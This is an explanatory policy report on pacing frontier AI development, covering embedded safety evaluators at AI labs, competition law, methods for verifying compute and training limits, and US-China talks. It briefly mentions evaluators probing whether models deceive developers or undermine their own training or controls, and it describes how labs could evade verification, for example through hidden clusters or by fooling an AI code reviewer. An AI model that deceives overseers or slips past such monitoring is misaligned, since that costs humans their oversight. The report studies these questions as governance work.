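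Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also supported the plan. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

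In his second essay, in November, Amodei asked for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. The AI Futures Project also leans towards starting with domestic law. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when labs build AI above a given level of capability, which a regulator could do separately for each lab.

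The critics disagree about what is wrong. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company currently in the lead design the remedy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the remedy is too weak. Amodei says that Anthropic can pull rivals towards better practices by being at the front, but concedes that this accelerates the field and that a lab can exert some of the same pull from behind. Mowshowitz takes the concession as a reason not to race for the lead.

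### What embedded evaluators may see and say

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given the outside evaluator METR access to the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. A month later, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; the safety nonprofit Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

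The terms differ a great deal. These were the arrangements with the clearest published terms in early December 2026:

| Evaluator and lab | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal information, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Its own findings, after narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
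| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use of models, within an agreed scope | Reports, including an account of its own limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests | Findings on released models, after redactions |

Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can demand redactions in categories set beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Disputes are likely to continue, because details of how a lab trains its models can be both valuable secrets and evidence of how risky those models are.

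Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see the unpublished evidence and give the public reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is modeled on banking supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks. But banks can't choose their examiners, who answer to the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

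OpenAI's terms are stricter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models undermine their own training or controls. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

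Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise in September. If Anthropic opened up partly because it expected OpenAI to do the same, a weaker programme at OpenAI gives Anthropic a reason to trust OpenAI's next promise less.

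None of these arrangements is designed to show one lab how far along another is. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results. Its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Rivals will therefore read only about released models, which they can already test themselves. An evaluator could certify that a lab's safety tests are excellent without revealing whether the lab is two months ahead or behind.

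METR works at both labs, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic also withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may work for other companies too. These restrictions make it easier for a lab to let evaluators in, but they also stop anyone, including METR, from comparing the two labs and telling them how close they are.

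Evaluators can report on a lab's speed if the lab agrees. METR did so in its November report, although ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that this work was separate from the embedded programme. METR's researchers started on 12 August and published on 5 November, so anything they found in the first days took 12 weeks to reach a rival, longer than the typical lead on Epoch's index. That delay may be short enough to correct a belief about next year, but it would be long for a rival deciding whether to match a six-week pause. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that such delays can make pacing harder to sustain.

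Money is the other weak point. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its November report. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Accenture, which will also evaluate Anthropic's models, has closer financial ties to the company. Anthropic will pay it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

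On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they examine. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that standard, because it had announced in December 2025 that it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's models with clients. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funds should eventually pay for evaluations.

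### What competition law allows

Labs that exchanged their plans directly could break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those among competitors to fix prices or limit output, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to train or release models more slowly resembles a limit on output.

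A lab can legally slow down alone, and a second lab can legally notice and follow. The law forbids them to agree to slow down, and a court can infer an agreement from private contacts and matching behaviour. Anthropic could announce its delay publicly with little risk, but calling OpenAI first to ask whether it would delay too would have been riskier. This makes it harder to put into practice the models in which labs stop together on a shared date, because the safest legal course is for one lab to go first.

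Good intentions may not protect labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court said that the Sherman Act leaves no room for a defence that competition itself is harmful. Labs would be making much the same argument if they said that competition leads to unsafe AI.

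Sharing information without any agreement on pace is less dangerous but can still be illegal, particularly if the information concerns recent events or future plans and identifies each company. US agencies used to publish a safe harbour for healthcare providers exchanging data on prices and costs. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be at least three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but such precautions, which are the usual ones, suit AI badly because there are only three leading American labs and many of their leads are shorter than three months.

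European law is at least as strict. Article 101 of the EU treaty specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Labs would also be agreeing to hold technology back, although they would be trying to make their products safer, whereas the carmakers colluded to make theirs dirtier than they could have been.

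Article 101 exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that they give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions, and do not eliminate competition. A shared safety test could meet those conditions much more easily than a shared limit on how fast labs develop AI.

American law leaves room for cooperation as well. Competitors can set safety standards together. A 1984 statute, later extended to standards bodies, requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and limits damages if the partners notify the government. Labs can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, with protection from antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical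 supplies during the pandemic. No one has tested whether it could cover an agreement to build AI more slowly, and a president who opposes slowing down is unlikely to try.

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. As of early December 2026, neither the US government nor the EU appears to have granted the antitrust waiver this would require. A court may rule first in the consumers' lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Until then, the labs can publish what they like about themselves, work on safety standards, and share information with outsiders who don't pass it to competitors. This works fairly well for embedded evaluators, but it doesn't let labs exchange training schedules, from which they would learn the most about a rival's plans.

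### Whether coordination protects the leaders

Competition regulators are suspicious of such agreements because companies often have selfish reasons for them. Three labs that agreed to slow down could spend less on research and keep selling their existing models to customers who had no better alternative. They could also write safety rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Karpf points out that when Amodei published his essay, Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

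Amodei's defenders can reply that parts of his plan don't protect incumbents. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also opposes weakening AI companies' liability for harm their products cause, and says that obeying the new rules shouldn't shield them from lawsuits. A company mainly interested in keeping out competitors would be more likely to ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. But he also supports tighter chip controls on China and action against unauthorised distillation, in which one lab trains its model on the outputs of another's, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Both measures would hurt challengers, whatever his reasons for supporting them.

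The design of a speed limit matters more than who suggests it. Suppose a follower is four months behind and a rule makes every lab go at half speed. The follower stays just as far behind in capability, and the leader stays first for as long as the rule lasts. Now suppose the rule applies only above a certain level of capability, which the leader has just reached. The follower can continue at full speed for the four months it needs to reach that level. The leader makes only two months' worth of progress in that time, which halves its lead in capability. Because this rule weakens the leader's position, a leader that supported it could better answer the charge that it is protecting itself. But the rule would also bring rivals closer together just as their AI systems became dangerous, and several of the race models suggest that close rivals are most tempted to cut safety.

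If a government set the limit, the leading labs couldn't choose the terms alone, which would address part of the objection. A legal limit would also avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with one another. They could still lobby for a limit that suits them. Amodei argues that laws take time and that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime, but this would bring back both problems until a law passes.

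## How a slowdown could be checked, and who would be left out

A law that limits how fast labs develop AI won't reassure a lab that suspects its rivals of breaking it. Countries are even more suspicious of each other than labs are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on how to check compliance, quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

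Labs could agree not to train any model with more than a certain number of computing operations, or not to let AI speed up their research beyond a certain rate. A large training run leaves plenty of evidence because it keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Automated research is harder to detect because it consists of AI models reading, writing code and running small experiments, often on the same chips used to answer customers' questions.

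### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Most rely on controlling the specialised chips that train models, so inspectors first have to know where the chips are.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and trace it through packaging and sale to the data centre that installs it.

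Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could identify many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. The count would also miss smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions smuggling allegations that surfaced before the two presidents met in November.

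Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One automated search of satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records also help, since AI chips draw a steady load day and night, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too. There may be as many as 30,000 data centres above one megawatt. If a test wrongly flagged only 2 percent of them, inspectors would visit up to 600 sites unnecessarily.

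These limits matter because a small hidden cluster can do a lot of training if it has enough time. Suppose that each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of its maximum:

| Hidden chips | Operations in nine and a half months | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10²⁴ | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 10²⁵ | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
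| 10,000 | 10²⁶ | Cooling towers beside an oddly small building |
| 100,000 | 10²⁷ | A site that is difficult to conceal |

Proposals for a strict limit on training set it anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of enforcing the highest limit, but someone could secretly exceed the lowest using equipment inside a container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a determined state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and that the 10-megawatt figure is based on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

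### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what it is computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a method that later plans have borrowed from. Under this method, software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in the chip's memory. The lab keeps records of every training run. An inspector later chooses some chips, retrieves the saved weights and asks the lab to prove which run produced them. Repeating a short stretch of that run shows whether the records are genuine. If no declared run matches the weights, the lab has trained a model it did not declare.

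Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a lab with 100,000 chips uses 10,000 of them for a secret run, a random sample of 29 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those chips. If the secret run uses only 1,000 chips, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

Inspections every three months might reveal cheating too late to hold nearly level labs to a slowdown. A lab that starts cheating on a random date has about six and a half weeks on average before the next inspection, and up to three months. That average is about as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index.

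Chips could instead report their own use continuously. They could send signed records of their work to an inspector, or refuse to run without a licence that needs regular renewal. But the United States and China might each suspect the other of tampering with the chips or hiding a backdoor in them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* tries to avoid this problem by recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on any processor that both sides have to trust. The records are raw evidence of what the chips did, so inspectors would still have to work out whether it was allowed.

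### Inspectors and whistleblowers

People can notice things that a chip count misses. American regulators have stationed inspectors full-time at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI inspectors could work similarly, as the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI partly do. Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An international scheme might also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

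California's SB 53 protects lab employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it's less clear that the law would protect someone who revealed only that a lab had broken a voluntary promise to slow down. Whistleblowers can also take a long time to appear. Biopreparat, the civilian front for Soviet biological weapons work, had existed for about 15 years when a defector described it to Britain. A lab that handed most of its research to AI agents would also employ fewer people who might report it.

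A right to inspect helps little if nobody uses it. Scher notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a facility each method can find, but not how quickly. The lags below are rough guesses based on how each method works:

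| Method | Likely detection lag | Common false alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip sales | Weeks to months | Late paperwork, broken chips | Smuggled chips, and those sold before tracking began |
| Satellite images | Often none, since construction takes months | Ordinary data centres | Small sites, and what the chips compute |
| Power records | Days to weeks | Smelters, cryptocurrency mines | Sites with their own generators |
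| Training logs | About half the time between inspections | Lost records, runs that don't repeat exactly | Chips that inspectors don't know about |
| Chips that report their use | Minutes to days | Faults, unusual but legal work | Older chips, and ones that someone has altered |
| Inspections | None to months | Legal research that looks suspicious | Whatever happens between visits |
| Whistleblowers | Days to years | Grudges and misunderstandings | Small, loyal teams and AI agents |

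### Better algorithms and small experiments

Better algorithms weaken all the methods that count computing operations, because they let a lab build a more capable model without using more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in 27 months. The smallest cluster that could train it in secret would shrink from 10,000 chips, which satellites can usually find, to 1,000, which they usually can't. Automated research could shorten the 27 months considerably.

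Inspectors can't easily stop this progress by watching for experiments. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody can reliably find every cluster of that size, and a lab could run thousands of such experiments on its permitted computers.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. A lab that has secretly found a new method will therefore want to try it on a big cluster, which inspectors are more likely to be watching. Scher suggests reviewing the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. An AI reviewer could do this and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation, though the lab might learn to fool it.

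A limit on automated research would need close supervision. Inspectors would have to continually read or classify the work of a lab's own models, and a lab could split a forbidden project into pieces that look harmless. It could also call the project safety research, which would sometimes be true, as it was for some of the work behind ChatGPT.

### What is ready now

Governments could start using some of these methods soon. Scher thinks whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence gathering and signed statements from several employees would be straightforward to set up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable today, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It reports that the strictest kind of audit, which combines surprise visits, destructive testing of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, isn't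 yet feasible.

Checking how chips are used needs much more research, and the surveys are vague about how long it would take, but it could be years. Suppose that engineers need two years to build a reporting system into new chips, that the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, and that owners keep their old chips. Five years after the work begins, and three years after the first new chips go on sale, one-eighth of the world's AI compute will still come from chips without the system. Devices that inspectors attach to existing chips could be ready sooner, if both sides trusted them.

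*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends starting work on verification early because some steps can't begin until others have finished. It also warns that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make verification much harder in the meantime.

If a reliable verification system isn't ready when governments want a deal, they have cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes countries giving inspectors full access to everything their chips run or, as a last resort, switching the chips off and letting a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching off a data centre's chips would prove that it had stopped training, but would also prevent it from serving customers.

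### When proof exposes too much

Full access would create a problem that has prevented many arms agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that the country becomes less secure. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, so rivals may keep arming even though each would prefer an agreement that both obeyed.

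Suppose that a slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, but neither will trust the other unless inspectors see at least 60 percent of the other's computing. Every 10 percent that inspectors see exposes secrets worth 2, so each country would lose secrets worth 12. That is more than the slowdown is worth, so both refuse. If a better method gave the same assurance after inspecting only 30 percent, the loss would fall to 6 and they could agree.

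Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, these three contests account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries.

The test ban talks of the early 1960s show one way to reach a deal when rivals can't agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered no more than three. In 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance. The arms race continued through underground tests, which the treaty still allowed.

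The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is in some ways easier to manage for AI compute. Large data centres are visible from space, so a country gives away little by declaring where they are. Counting chips reveals roughly how much compute a country has, which its rivals can often estimate anyway. Software can check a file and report only whether it breaks a rule, whereas a human inspector would see the file's other contents too.

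But the most valuable secrets in AI are unusually easy to steal. Scher points out that a secret about algorithms is often a small piece of knowledge, so an inspector who sees a training run may be able to describe its main idea in a sentence. Monitoring equipment might also give a rival a way to copy model weights or sabotage a cluster. Countries use the same chips for commerce, science and military work, so inspectors looking for forbidden training could come across all three.

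Two rivals could therefore probably agree to limit the largest training runs without exposing much. Checking a limit on automated research would expose more, because inspectors would have to look closely at what a lab is trying to discover. A deal that covers only large training runs, which are easier to see, could push competition towards algorithms, as the test ban pushed nuclear explosions underground.

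The trade-off is less severe within one country. American labs share a government, which can punish an inspector who leaks and protect a lab from theft. Their main worry is that a competitor will learn their methods, and an evaluator who reports only violations can greatly reduce that risk.

### How long members can wait for outsiders

Even perfect monitoring shows only what the members of an agreement are doing. Suppose a Chinese lab is seven months behind the leading American labs, which is the average gap on Epoch AI's index. If the American labs agree to slow to half speed and the Chinese lab keeps its pace, it catches up in 14 months, because it makes 14 months' worth of progress in that time while the American labs make seven.

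In general, a follower that starts *L* months behind and continues at full speed catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months, where *s* is the members' speed as a share of full speed. These are the results for the average gap and for the shortest and longest ones that Epoch AI has recorded:

| Members' speed | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 7 months behind | Follower 14 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
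| Complete stop | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 16 months | 28 months | 56 months |

The slowdown delays the most capable AI by no more than the follower's original lag, however the members spread it out. They fall seven months behind their old schedule whether they stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14. From then on the follower has the most capable AI, and if it is careless, further restraint by the members does little to reduce the danger.

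Followers may not be able to maintain full speed, though. They learn from the leaders' published work and released models, and some train on the leaders' outputs, so a slower leader gives them less to copy. If a follower's own speed dropped to 80 percent, it would need 23 months instead of 14 to catch members moving at half speed, and the members would gain almost 12 months of delay. If the members moved at 80 percent or more, the follower would never catch up.

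Limits on chip sales can also hold a follower back. In the ownership data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips (5 to 6 percent), though Chinese labs can rent others abroad. Amodei supports tighter controls partly because he wants a slowdown that doesn't let China overtake. Mowshowitz lists the three American bills Amodei is backing for this purpose. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. The same tracking could later help inspectors check an agreement, but China is less likely to join one if it sees the tracking mainly as a way to hold China back.

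### Open-weight models and new labs

If the members slowed to half speed, an open-weight developer that was four months behind and kept going at full speed could catch up in eight months. A member that breaks its promise can usually withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once other people have copied it.

Open-weight models also make hidden clusters more useful. A secret project now needs skilled researchers, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier of AI. Once a downloadable model can do their work, a secret project will need little more than chips. An agreement that included the leading labs but ignored open-weight releases might therefore get harder to enforce with each new release.

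New labs can join the race, and more will be able to as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. The parties to an agreement can lower its compute limit in response, but then they have to monitor more companies, including many that pose no danger. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, fears a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules under an antitrust waiver and concentrate power further. If outsiders expect that, they have less reason to obey rules they didn't help to write.

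The leading labs could invite outsiders to help set the limit, or offer them safety research and access to chips in return for obeying it. The members would have to give something up either way, and if a follower later left the agreement, the chips they had shared would help it catch up faster.

### A speed limit on self-improving AI

A full slowdown may not be possible, so Amodei has proposed a narrower rule on using AI to build its successors. Anthropic says for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he recommends an industry rule of waiting 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic's own wait could get longer.

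If a lab trained such a model every four months and could do nothing useful while it waited, a 14-day wait would slow it by about 10 percent and a 90-day wait by about 43 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because its researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total. Waiting 90 days for each would add almost 18 months, which is a much more serious delay but far longer than the seven months by which Chinese labs trail on average. The 12-week delay is therefore feasible even if China doesn't take part, but the 18-month delay may not be.

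Amodei argues that rivals lose little by giving up the fastest kind of progress. DT Next reports that he compares this speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He ranks it as the second hardest of four possible global agreements. The easiest would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by shared testing of models before release. The hardest would be a limit on the overall pace of AI.

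Checking how a lab uses a model is harder than counting missiles was. To verify a 14-day wait, an evaluator has to know when training ended and how the lab used the model afterwards. The evaluator could find both in the lab's internal logs. But the lab might keep a nearly finished model officially "in training" while researchers used it, or decide that a new model didn't advance the frontier. It might also assign the model to safety work that improved capabilities too. An evaluator inside the company might notice these tricks, but a rival would see only a release date and perhaps a press statement.

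OpenAI has suggested basing limits on log-perplexity. A score is easier to write into a rule than a judgement about what counts as research, but regulators would first need a test that gives comparable results across labs.

### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at the next round, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control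 of nuclear weapons.

President Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue that would meet by November.

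The planned US-China channel for AI incidents still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two countries would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A likely example would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said it was good to have at least minimal safety measures. When asked what those would be, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký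 prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

As of early December, the two governments had not announced a limit on training, a speed limit on self-improving AI or any plan to inspect each other's data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

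An incident channel could still somewhat affect how fast labs move. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to check its own models and pause some training. A Chinese lab that received a similar warning might do the same, and neither country would have to let an inspector in.
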